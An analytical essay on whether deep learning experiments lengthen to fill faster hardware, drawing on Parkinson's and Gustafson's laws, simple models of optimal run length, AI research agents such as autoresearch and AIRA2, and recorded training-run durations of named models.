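# Parkinson's law in deep learning research: do experiments grow to fill the available compute?

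## What the claim says and where it comes from

Parkinson's law is the adage that work expands to fill the time available for it. In deep learning, the corresponding claim is that when researchers get faster or more plentiful chips, they run larger experiments, so each experiment takes about as long as before and the chips stay busy. The claim matters mostly for forecasting. If a laboratory's hardware becomes ten times faster but its researchers make every experiment ten times larger, the laboratory won't run more experiments or finish each one sooner.

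### Parkinson's essay

The phrase "Parkinson's law" comes from a satirical essay on the British civil service by the naval historian C. Northcote Parkinson, which The Economist printed in November 1955. In *Parkinson's Law*, Parkinson (1955) called it a "commonplace observation" that work expands to fill the time available. His example was an elderly lady who spends a whole day sending a postcard to her niece, which would take a busy man three minutes.

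Parkinson used the term "law" for a separate claim about staff. He argued that officials want subordinates, not rivals, and that they make work for each other. An official who feels overworked therefore asks for two assistants, each assistant in time gets two more, and seven people now do what one did before. In his example, they consult one another over a letter and redraft it until the senior official, late in the evening, changes it back to the reply he would have written alone. Parkinson also gave figures from two departments. Between 1914 and 1928 the Royal Navy went from 62 capital ships in commission to 20 and lost almost a third of its men, while the number of Admiralty officials rose from 2,000 to 3,569. The Colonial Office grew from 372 officials in 1935 to 1,661 in 1954, by which time the empire it administered was shrinking every year. From these figures Parkinson concluded that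 staff grows by between 5.17 and 6.56 percent a year, whatever the amount of work, and he supplied an equation for this growth.

The precision is part of the joke, and two departments are thin evidence for a law. Later usage has mostly kept the remark about time and dropped the argument about bureaucracy. Both the remark and the argument assume that the extra effort doesn't change the result, whether that is the niece's postcard or the reply to the correspondent. It is easy to carry this assumption over into computing without noticing.

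### From offices to computers

Programmers adapted Parkinson's law to computer memory. The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, lists *Parkinson's Law of Data* as "Data expands to fill the space available for storage", and explains that more memory encourages techniques that need more memory. The entry's figures fit the slogan only loosely. According to the entry, memory use doubled about every 18 months and the memory a dollar could buy doubled about every 12, so over three years use would have grown fourfold and affordable memory eightfold.

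Wirth (1995), a computer scientist complaining about bloated programs, put a similar line about software and memory next to a harsher one, credited to Martin Reiser, that software slows down more rapidly than hardware speeds up. The harsher line is now called Wirth's law. It implies longer waits, whereas Parkinson's law implies the same wait for a bigger job. The Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, is the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption of it. It does not specify how long any single job takes.

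The closest ancestor of the deep learning claim came out of a dispute over parallel computers, which split a job among many processors. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that such machines would disappoint, because some part of almost every program is serial: its steps have to follow one another, and extra processors cannot help with them. If *s* is the serial share of the running time on one processor and *N* is the number of processors, then

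speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*).

If a job takes 10 hours on one processor, with 1 hour of serial work and 9 hours that processors can share, ten processors cut the shared part to 0.9 hours. The job then takes 1.9 hours, a speedup of about 5.3. Even with unlimited processors, the serial work would still take an hour, so the speedup can never pass 10.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that almost nobody uses a bigger machine this way. Users control the fineness of the grid in a simulation, the number of time steps and much else, and they usually adjust these until the program finishes in the time they want. It is more realistic, he wrote, to assume that "run time, not problem size, is constant". In the example, the user who gets ten processors still lets the job run for 10 hours. One hour goes to the serial part, which hardly grows with the problem, and in the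 other nine the ten processors do 90 hours' worth of shared work. One processor would need 91 hours for this larger job, so the speedup is 9.1. In general, with *s′* the serial share of the time on the parallel machine,

scaled speedup = *s′* + (1 − *s′*) × *N*.

Gustafson, who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a United States government laboratory, had timings for three physics programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs had serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8 percent and ran 1,016 to 1,021 times faster than one processor would have run the same enlarged problems. Amdahl's formula with those shares gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 times.

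Shi (1996), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, showed that the two formulas are identical once "serial share" is defined the same way in both. In the enlarged job, the serial hour is 1/91 of the work, and putting 1/91 into Amdahl's formula gives 9.1 again. Amdahl and Gustafson made different assumptions about whether users keep the problem size or the running time fixed. Gustafson's timings establish that near-perfect speedups were attainable on enlarged problems, but his evidence about what users do is weaker. He drew on practice in physical simulation and gave no survey of users or of how long their programs ran.

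A finer grid also gives the engineer a more accurate answer, whereas spending all day on the postcard did not improve it. Although the deep learning claim is named after Parkinson, it mostly follows Gustafson's reasoning.

### Early statements in deep learning

AlexNet was the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained it on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many operations in parallel. They wrote that the main limits on the network's size were the GPUs' memory and the training time they were willing to tolerate, which was five to six days. They expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (2024) quotes that sentence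 as a sign of how much of AlexNet's success its creators attributed to size.

They were willing to wait days for a run and wanted a larger network, which suggests that they would have used a faster GPU to train a larger network in the same week, though they did not write this. But memory also limited the network's size, so a faster GPU with no more memory would have shortened the run without making room for a larger network.

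Five years later Sutskever, by then at the AI laboratory OpenAI, was more explicit in a July 2017 email to Elon Musk, an early funder, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal dispute with Musk. Sutskever wrote that breakthroughs in AI had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, which he called a fact about human psychology more than about AI. Researchers struggle to keep everything in their heads and improve on the last attempt when experiments take longer than that, and if experiments are shorter, "you'll just use a bigger model". The computation that fits into 7 to 10 days therefore limits what researchers are likely to discover.

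In an email from the month before, Sutskever attributed 95 percent of progress to running big experiments quickly and thought running many experiments was much less useful. A large cluster had once only let researchers run more experiments at a time, so a university laboratory could compete with Google. By 2017 researchers could join hundreds of chips to run an experiment 100 times bigger than one machine could handle, in comparable time. He expected OpenAI to need fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger, to win the full five-a-side version of the video game Dota 2.

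These emails are good evidence of how one leading researcher thought, but not of how long experiments in general lasted. Sutskever gave no data for the 7 to 10 days, and a rule about breakthroughs leaves out all the runs that led nowhere. He was also asking for money, and in the July email he proposed going from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. In the same email he forecast that within about four years a single overnight experiment might use enough compute to produce human-level AI, which fits poorly with a fixed duration of about a week.

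There is no known founding text for the machine-learning version of Parkinson's law. Sutskever's July email is the closest to an early statement, but he doesn't mention Parkinson in it.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations a computation uses or, more loosely, the hardware capacity to perform them. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations hardware performs each second. Counting conventions vary a little. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research group that collects data on AI, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP because chip makers usually do so in their specifications. For large totals, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second,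 or roughly 10²⁰ FLOP.

The compute of a training run is a product of four quantities:

compute = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used to train AlexNet. Training took about 5.5 days, or 475,200 seconds, on two GPUs that could each perform at most 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed 33 percent utilisation, based on its own experience with GPUs. Multiplying these figures gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. The utilisation figure is the least certain of them.

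In this calculation, utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that the run achieves. The word can also mean the share of time that a chip spends running jobs. A GPU can run jobs around the clock and still do only a third of the arithmetic it could, so a utilisation figure is hard to interpret without knowing which measure is meant.

With chips ten times faster and the same utilisation, AlexNet's creators could have trained the same network in about 13 hours. Or they could have trained for the same 5.5 days and used 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP on a larger network or more data. Parkinson's law in deep learning is the prediction that researchers choose the longer run.

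### Three versions of the claim

People who invoke the law may mean any of three propositions, which use the following terms. A final training run is the run that produces a released model. Research compute is the compute a laboratory uses for experiments and other development work outside its final training runs. A near-frontier experiment is one at or close to the scale of the largest models of its time.

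The constant-duration claim is that when hardware gets faster, researchers enlarge their experiments, so the experiments take about as long as before. In terms of the identity, the compute of each run grows in proportion to the product of chips, speed and utilisation, so time stays constant. Runs that became steadily shorter or longer would count against the claim. The published evidence is mixed. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found no average relation between year and length across 95 runs, whereas Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

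The full-use claim is that researchers and laboratories use all the compute they can get. It concerns the whole stock of hardware and applies whether the work consists of a few large jobs or many small ones. Evidence against it would include chips that sat idle for long periods while researchers were free to use them, or a laboratory that left part of its computing budget unspent. Low arithmetic utilisation on busy chips would not count as evidence against it, since the cause may only be the difficulty of feeding data to a fast processor.

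The constant-count claim is that the number of useful experiments does not rise with compute, because each experiment grows in step with the largest models. A reader made this case in a comment on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. The reader was responding to the argument that compute shortages cannot matter much to AI research, given that the field's compute had already grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet. The commenter argued that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, whose number had not grown over that time. If hardware had improved as it did but nobody had been allowed to run anything larger than AlexNet, the commenter thought it much more plausible that extra compute would have stopped helping. This thought experiment comes with no count of experiments, though economists have since written the idea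 into formal models of research output. A rising number of near-frontier experiments would weaken the claim. So would evidence that lessons from small experiments carry over to large models, because small experiments would then be useful too.

Some of these propositions can be true while others are false. A hypothetical laboratory has 100 chips, and each experiment uses 10 of them for a week, so it runs 10 experiments at a time and 520 a year. Its chips then become ten times faster, while the largest models in the field come to need ten times as much compute. The table shows some ways the laboratory could respond.

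| Response | Chips per experiment | Duration | Experiments a year | Versions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge each experiment tenfold | 10 | 1 week | 520 | all three |
| Enlarge each tenfold and spread it over every chip | 100 | 17 hours | 520 | full use, constant count |
| Keep the old size and run more | 10 | 17 hours | 5,200 | full use |
| Enlarge each tenfold and run half as many | 10 | 1 week | 260 | constant duration, constant count |
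| Enlarge each tenfold and buy ten times as many chips | 10 | 1 week | 5,200 | constant duration, full use |

For the laboratory that keeps its experiments at the old size, the table is based on the assumption that researchers can still learn something about the new, larger models from its 5,200 runs. If they cannot, the laboratory has no useful experiments left and is not a counterexample to the constant-count claim. Anyone testing that claim therefore has to decide what makes an experiment useful before counting experiments.

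None of the versions, by itself, implies that the extra compute is wasted. A laboratory could satisfy all of them and still learn more from its 520 large experiments than it did from 520 small ones, much as Gustafson's engineers got better answers from finer grids. It could also learn no more than before, as in Parkinson's office. To tell which happened, one has to look at what the larger experiments found, because run lengths and chip usage could be the same in both cases.

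## How a researcher decides how large an experiment to run

A laboratory whose chips become ten times faster can run larger experiments or more of them. A larger run usually gives better evidence about how an idea will work in the large models that laboratories release, but it takes longer, and a researcher cannot build on a result until it arrives. Google Research's *Computer Systems for Machine Learning*, which describes the group's software platforms, lists among its aims a turnaround time "measured in hours not weeks" for experiments on large, real-world datasets. This suggests that one large laboratory saw waiting as a drawback, though it does not show how long experiments took.

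### A model in which hardware speed drops out

A simple model makes the trade-off precise. It is an illustration only, with invented numbers, and doesn't come from the literature. One researcher has one machine and works on one experiment at a time, under three assumptions:

- An experiment that uses compute *C* is worth *C^b*, where *b* is a number between 0 and 1. With *b* = 0.3, ten times the compute makes an experiment about twice as valuable.
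- The experiment runs for *C*/*H* days, where *H* is the speed of the machine in units of compute per day.
- Thinking, coding and reading the results take another *s* days, whatever the size of the experiment. The machine is idle during that time.

If *t* = *C*/*H* is the run time, each experiment takes *t* + *s* days from start to finish, and the value the researcher produces per day is

value per day = (*Ht*)^*b* / (*t* + *s*).

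Making the run 1 percent longer raises the top of this fraction by about *b* percent. It raises the bottom by a smaller or larger amount, depending on how much of the cycle the run already takes up: *t*/(*t* + *s*) percent. The researcher should keep lengthening the run while the top grows faster than the bottom, and stop when the two are equal:

*b* = *t* / (*t* + *s*), which gives *t* = *bs* / (1 − *b*).

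The best run time does not depend on the hardware speed *H*, because a faster machine multiplies the value of every possible run time by the same factor, *H^b*.

With *b* = 0.3 and *s* = 2 days, the best run time is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 days, or about 21 hours. When the machine becomes ten times faster, the researcher still runs each experiment for 21 hours, so each one uses ten times as much compute. The table compares this with keeping the experiments at their old size.

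| | Run time | Compute per experiment | Experiments a year | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine | 21 hours | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| Machine ten times faster, experiments the same size | 2 hours | 1 | 175 | 1.4 |
| Machine ten times faster, experiments ten times larger | 21 hours | 10 | 128 | 2.0 |

Even an infinitely fast machine would let the researcher run only 43 percent more experiments of the old size, because the two days of thinking and coding would remain. Those two days limit the speedup just as serial work does in Amdahl's formula, and the researcher gets around this limit as Gustafson's engineers did, by making the job larger.

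The constant-duration claim therefore holds in this model. Ten times as much hardware only doubles output, but any other run time would produce less. The full-use claim fails because the machine runs only 30 percent of the time and is otherwise idle until the researcher is ready to use it again.

The result also depends on *s* staying the same. If larger experiments need more engineering, *s* grows with them and the best run time grows too. Better software tools that halve *s* would halve the best run time. Developers planning a final training run also have to consider that starting later would let them use better hardware, but this hardly matters for an experiment that lasts a day.

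### When returns to size fall off faster

The constant run time comes from the assumption that 1 percent more compute always adds *b* percent to an experiment's value. If that percentage shrinks as experiments get larger, faster hardware makes the best run shorter.

Suppose that an experiment is worth ln(*C*), the natural logarithm of its compute, with *C* measured in units of the smallest informative run. A run of one unit is then worth nothing, and each tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount of value. The researcher now maximises ln(*Ht*)/(*t* + *s*), and setting the derivative to zero gives

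1 + *s*/*t* = ln(*Ht*).

This equation has no simple solution, but it is easy to solve numerically. Let *s* be 1 day. With *H* = 100 units a day, the best run time is about 0.38 days, since 1 + 1/0.38 and ln(38) are both about 3.6. With *H* = 10,000, it is about 0.157 days, where both sides are about 7.4. The hundredfold increase in *H* shortens the best run from about nine hours to just under four.

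When the machine became 100 times faster, the researcher made each experiment about 41 times larger and cut its run time by more than half. Someone who looked only at experiment sizes might mistake this growth for Parkinson's law, because telling the two cases apart requires the run times.

The smallest informative run may also grow. If the largest models in the field become 100 times larger over the same period, an experiment may have to be 100 times larger before a researcher can learn anything about them from it. Measured in units of this new minimum, the machine still does 100 units a day, and the best run time is still 0.38 days. Run times would stay constant even though value depends on the logarithm of compute, and the researcher would produce no more per day than before. A rising minimum size therefore leads to both the constant-count claim and the constant-duration claim.

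*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 language models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and measured how often results from the small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. The share of correct predictions rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used to make them. Predictions from models with 150 million parameters, which took roughly 2 percent of the compute needed at 1 billion, were correct about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

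This favours the logarithmic case, with two reservations. The share of correct predictions cannot exceed 100 percent, so the curve must eventually flatten. The value of an experiment also need not be proportional to that share, because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal datasets does little harm.

Magnusson and colleagues also found that the size of the smallest informative run varies enormously with the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, runs with 1/100,000 of the target run's compute consistently predicted which dataset was better. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, runs were uninformative below a certain amount of compute, above which predictions improved with the logarithm of compute. The minimum also depends on the set-up. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly changing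 a small model's learning rate, the size of its adjustments during training, could reverse which of two datasets came out ahead. A researcher choosing a run size therefore has to guess how the reliability of predictions changes with compute, and this relationship probably differs for each idea.

### Overlapping runs and memory limits

Few researchers sit idle during a run, so suppose that the researcher prepares the next experiment while the current one runs, and that the next experiment does not depend on the current result. A new experiment is then ready every *s* days. A run shorter than *s* leaves the machine idle, and a longer run makes prepared experiments wait. The best run time is therefore exactly *s*, which keeps the machine in constant use.

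This holds for both value curves, as long as a run of *s* days is at least 2.7 times the smallest informative size. So when experiments can overlap, the claim that their duration stays constant no longer depends on the power law, and the claim that researchers use all the available compute also holds. The weak point is the assumption that experiments are independent. The more each idea depends on the last result, the more the researcher's situation resembles the earlier model, in which the machine is sometimes idle.

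Researchers can also divide a cluster. They could run four experiments at once, each on a quarter of the chips for eight days, instead of running them one at a time on all the chips for two days each. Either way, they finish four experiments in eight days, with the same compute for each. Running one at a time gives the first result sooner, which matters if later ideas build on it. But a small model may not use hundreds of chips efficiently, and then dividing them is better. Run times can therefore change with how researchers divide their chips, even if experiments stay the same size.

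Memory is another limit, as it was for AlexNet. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* reports that the price of a gigabyte of memory stayed nearly the same for a decade, while the largest models were doubling in size every five months. A researcher whose new chip is faster but has no more memory can train the same model on more data, or split a larger model across several chips, though data must then move between them. The faster chip leads to a shorter run only if neither option is worthwhile.

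### Deadlines, quotas and reviewers

So far the researcher has cared only about what an experiment teaches. Other incentives can favour larger runs even when they teach little more.

A researcher with one experiment left to run and five days before a conference deadline gains little by finishing on the first day. The researcher has reason to use most of the five days, leaving some margin for a crash. This incentive keeps run times constant even as hardware gets faster. A quota that expires at the end of the month instead encourages researchers to use all their chip-hours, because they lose nothing by using leftover hours and may fear a smaller allocation next time if they leave many unused. But they can use up the quota with one large run or with hundreds of small ones. Both effects are deduced from the incentives, and it is hard to say how large they are in practice.

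There is more evidence on reviewers. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* asserts that reviewers ask for large-scale experiments, but it gives only one example. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2021 survey of 312 natural language processing researchers. About a third often or always felt that the community would have valued their work more, for instance by accepting a rejected paper, if they had had more compute. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and respondents may have wanted the compute for many extra runs, not for larger ones.

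Evidence that peer review pressures researchers into extra runs is mixed. In *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 33 percent of respondents agreed that open reviewing compels them to do additional, unnecessary analyses or experiments, and about 29 percent disagreed. To restrain reviewers, ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences on language processing, lists requests for extra experiments among the common problems in reviews in its guidelines. It considers such experiments "nice-to-have", and not a reason to reject a paper, unless the paper's claim depends on them. It also asks reviewers to request comparisons with closed commercial models only where the claim needs them.

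If reviewers prefer larger experiments, the effect in the model is like that of a higher *b*, because a larger run now brings the researcher recognition as well as information. Raising *b* from 0.3 to 0.5, with *s* still at 2 days, lengthens the best run from 21 hours to two days. The best length still doesn't depend on hardware speed, so a fixed preference for scale would lengthen runs once, but not again with each generation of chips. If reviewers instead compare each paper with the largest recent ones, their standard rises with the field's hardware, as the size of the smallest informative run may also do.

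### AI agents with little thinking time

Laboratories increasingly let AI agents write the code for an experiment, run it and choose the next one. An agent's *s* can be minutes instead of days, which makes the best run length much shorter. With *b* = 0.3 and *s* = 1 minute, the best run length under the power-law model is 26 seconds. Runs that short are useless for most purposes, so the power law cannot hold down to the smallest runs.

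In the logarithmic version, as *s* approaches zero, the best experiment shrinks to about 2.7 times the smallest informative run and stays there whatever the hardware speed. Faster chips then shorten each run proportionally and the agent does more runs, which is the opposite of Parkinson's law. This version predicts that agents left to maximise what they learn per day would favour many small runs, unless the minimum informative size rises or someone fixes the run time for them.

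Andrej Karpathy, who was on OpenAI's founding staff, published *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small program that fixes the size of every experiment at five minutes of training on one GPU. In each experiment, an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model. The agent keeps the change if the model's error falls and discards it otherwise, then tries another. It runs about 12 experiments an hour.

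Each autoresearch run lasts five minutes on any hardware, so a faster GPU does more training per run but doesn't change the number of runs. Karpathy said the fixed time keeps runs comparable when the agent changes the model's size or design, and lets the agent find the best model that the user's machine can train in that time. He also said it prevents people with different machines from comparing results. Autoresearch fits the constant-duration claim because a person fixed the run time, so it isn't evidence that agents prefer constant run times.

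Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11 percent. A single GPU can finish only 576 five-minute runs in 48 hours, so either the figures are approximate or the set-up differed from the published one.

SkyPilot, which makes software for launching jobs on clusters, gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. In its account, which is partly an advertisement, each five-minute run came with about one minute of set-up and thinking. Five minutes is the best run time in the power-law model only if *b* is 5/6, which would make an experiment with ten times the compute almost seven times as valuable. In the logarithmic model, five minutes is best if the smallest informative run takes about a minute and a half. That seems more believable for such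 a small language model, although Karpathy did not derive the five minutes this way.

The agent used the extra GPUs to run more experiments, about 90 an hour compared with about 10 on one GPU. It submitted about 910 in all, of which about 700 gave valid results and the rest crashed or stayed in the queue. At 90 runs an hour, training used at most 7.5 of the 16 GPU-hours available each hour, so the agent did not keep the cluster busy even though it thought for only a minute at a time. Faster chips make each experiment larger, because every autoresearch run trains for the same five minutes. Three of the GPUs were H200s, which completed about 9 percent more training steps in that time than the H100s did.

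The agent could also choose the model's size. It settled on a model twice as wide as the default; a still wider one did worse because it could not complete enough training steps in five minutes. Later experiments brought smaller improvements. The first 200 or so lowered the error measure by 0.022, the next 220 lowered it by 0.004, and the last 200 barely changed it. SkyPilot concluded that further gains would need new ideas about the model's design or longer runs. Once an agent can learn little more from five-minute runs, a larger experiment becomes more attractive, even if the agent still needs very little time to think.

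Agents may run experiments at several sizes. Without being told to, SkyPilot's agent tested ideas on the H100s and repeated the best two or three on the H200s. The repeats were useful because one learning-rate setting sometimes won on the slower chips but consistently lost on the faster ones. The cloud company Modal describes an agent that similarly tried ideas on single GPUs, then trained its top five configurations on eight GPUs each. Karpathy expects large laboratories to work this way too. Kahn quotes him as predicting that swarms of agents will tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to "increasingly larger scales". The number of small runs and the size of the largest runs can then grow together, so an average experiment size would describe neither.

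### AIRA₂ and the split between agents and hours

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) provides the more systematic measurements. It tested AIRA₂, a research agent from Meta, on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model for a given dataset. The agent keeps a shared pool of candidate solutions. Up to eight subagents, each with its own GPU, take solutions from the pool, change or combine them, train the result and return it with a score. The outcome measure is the agent's percentile rank among the human competitors, where 100 is first place.

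| Set-up | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 GPUs, no shared pool | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

These figures come from runs that used Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro as the language model, and each has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Going from one GPU to four helped a lot at every time limit, but going from four to eight made no detectable difference at 24 or 72 hours. Switching to a better language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, helped much more than the extra four GPUs, and with eight GPUs it reached a rank of 81.5 at 24 hours. However, some of the winning Kaggle solutions are public and may have been in the language models' training data.

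In the row without a shared pool, eight GPUs worked separately, so their experiments could not build on one another's results. After 72 hours, they had reached about the same rank as one GPU whose experiments built on earlier results. Overlapping runs are therefore worth less than the simple model with independent ideas implies.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to the ranks. With *N* subagents working for *t* hours, the predicted rank is

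*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* × log(*γt* + 1) × log(*βN* + 1).

The fitted values are *α* = 0.973, *γ* = 2.631 and *β* = 4.854. With these values, the formula's predictions match the measured ranks if the logarithms are to base 10. For eight subagents and 24 hours, *g* is then about 2.8 and the predicted rank is about 74, close to the measured 71.8. The formula accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the ranks (*R*² = 0.98).

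The fit gives limited support to the logarithmic case, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues assumed the curve's shape rather than inferring it from the data. They chose a formula that starts at zero, levels off towards 100 and has diminishing returns to both agents and hours. The formula also predicts a gain of about 4 points from the last four GPUs at 24 hours. The measured gain was 0.6 points, although the standard errors are too large to rule out either figure.

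They also used the formula to work out how to divide a fixed budget of *B* GPU-hours. The product of the two logarithms is largest when *βN* = *γt*, which gives

best number of subagents = √(*γB*/*β*).

With a budget of 24 GPU-hours, the best plan is about four subagents working for six hours. With ten times the budget, the best plan uses about 3.2 times as many subagents for about 3.2 times as long. Under this rule, a search with more hardware would take longer. But *t* is the length of the whole search, which contains many training runs, and every GPU in the tests was of the same type. The rule therefore can't be used to decide how large each experiment should be when chips get faster. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that the advantage of adding subagents is specific to AIRA₂'s design.

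AIRA₂ allows each run up to nine hours and shows the subagents how long their code took. In a competition to predict magnetic interactions between atoms, a subagent added a second prediction task to its model and the score got worse. According to the log, training had taken only 15 minutes and the error was still falling. At the next step the agent trained a larger model for longer, which earned a bronze medal, and later changes brought the solution to gold. The work expanded towards the time available, and the result improved. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose this example to show AIRA₂ succeeding, so it doesn't establish how often agents lengthen their runs or how often doing so helps.

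## How long training runs have lasted as hardware improved

In the power-law model, a researcher whose thinking time stays the same keeps runs at the same length when chips get faster. Published training times allow a rough check on this, but they are mostly for final training runs, since developers rarely report how long their smaller research experiments took. Developers also plan final runs around budgets and release dates, which matter less for experiments.

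### Run lengths of named models

Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models with their training times, some of which are estimated. The table shows seven models from the list and two from 2026. The last column is compute divided by time, so it depends on the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation.

| Model | Published | Days | Compute (FLOP) | Average FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5.5 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.0 × 10¹² |
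| Transformer | 2017 | 3.5 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹³ |
| BERT-Large | 2018 | 4 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 15 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 95 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 89 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 90 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 33 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| MAI-Base-1 | 2026 | 21 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁸ |

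The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all later language models, including BERT-Large, an early Google model. OpenAI made GPT-3 and GPT-4, Meta made Llama, and xAI made Grok.

The compute figures for the 2026 models are approximate and assume six operations per token for each active parameter, where a token is a word or part of a word. Trinity Large uses 13 billion parameters for each token and trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). MAI-Base-1 uses 34.7 billion parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

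Microsoft did not state how long the run took, but its report gives enough information to estimate it. Failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours, and the ideal training time was 90 percent of the actual time. If the 51 hours are the other 10 percent, the run took 510 hours, or about 21 days. *MAI-1*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, makes this calculation and finds the result consistent with the 20 percent arithmetic utilisation that Microsoft cites.

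Compute grew about 600-fold between AlexNet and BERT-Large, but the runs did not get longer, which fits the claim that run duration stays constant. Later runs fit the claim less well. GPT-3 took about four times as long as BERT-Large, and GPT-4 took six times as long as GPT-3.

Even so, developers used most of the extra hardware to do more computation. Rahman, in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*, reports that Llama 3.1 used 16,384 GPUs, compared with AlexNet's two. At the Llama run's average rate, the computation for training AlexNet would take a tenth of a second. Llama 3.1 used about 80 million times as much compute as AlexNet and trained for 16 times as long. The constant-duration claim is therefore wrong by a factor of 16 here, a much smaller error than the factor of millions that comes from assuming developers keep the job the same and finish sooner.

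The largest runs also have similar lengths. The six runs on Epoch AI's list that used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, for models published between March 2023 and February 2025, all lasted between 89 and 104 days, though the largest used about 30 times as much compute as the smallest. This roughly fits the claim that run length stays constant, but three months is much longer than Sutskever's 7 to 10 days. Some of the lengths may be estimates based partly on what the estimators thought was typical, which would make the runs look more similar in length than they were.

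### Averages and frontier runs

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a 2023 study by students in a mentorship programme with Epoch AI, found no relation on average between a training run's year and its length. The study combined Epoch's datasets into 746 runs, but only 95 had usable data, mostly because the other entries did not record how long training took. The longest of the 95 lasted 4,320 hours, or six months, and dated from 2019. The GPUs were on average 2.54 years old when developers used them.

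Epoch AI estimates that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This estimate covers a narrower group of 38 language models that were among the five largest by compute when they came out. Both findings can hold because the average over all runs can stay flat while the largest runs get longer. The 2023 study also found a clear but noisy rise in the length of each year's longest run. Extending that trend gave a longest run of 6.6 months in 2030. Part of the rise may be an artefact, because the data contained more runs from 2019 to 2022 than from 2013 to 2018, and a larger sample is more likely to include a very long run.

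The two analyses also cover different years. The study dates from 2023, so its data cannot include Llama 3.1, Grok 3 or most of the other runs that lasted about three months.

Training runs have grown about 1.2-fold longer each year since 2010, according to Epoch AI's current list, which leaves out models fine-tuned from existing ones. The median run lasted between two and seven days in every year from 2012 to 2018, then rose, with a dip in 2020, to about 20 days in 2022 and 30 days in 2024. Each of the early medians comes from only 6 to 11 runs, and the mix of models changed over time, but the list gives little support to the idea that typical run lengths stayed constant after 2018.

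The list also includes two runs from before the study that lasted longer than its six-month maximum. DeepMind's DreamerV3, a game-playing system, trained for 272 days, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, trained for 296 days.

The reason run lengths began to rise around 2018 is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of the largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around then. It tentatively suggested that earlier experiments had been small compared with the available hardware, so developers could quickly move to bigger clusters until runs reached about 10²² FLOP. Beyond that, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips. If so, developers may have trained for longer to keep increasing compute once chips became harder to add. The full-use claim would also be false for much of the 2010s, because developers had left available compute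 unused.

### Where the growth in compute came from

Run length can be compared directly with the other sources of growth. For the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI estimated how quickly chip speed, the number of chips and training time each grew. Compute is the product of these quantities and utilisation, so their yearly growth factors multiply:

1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.65.

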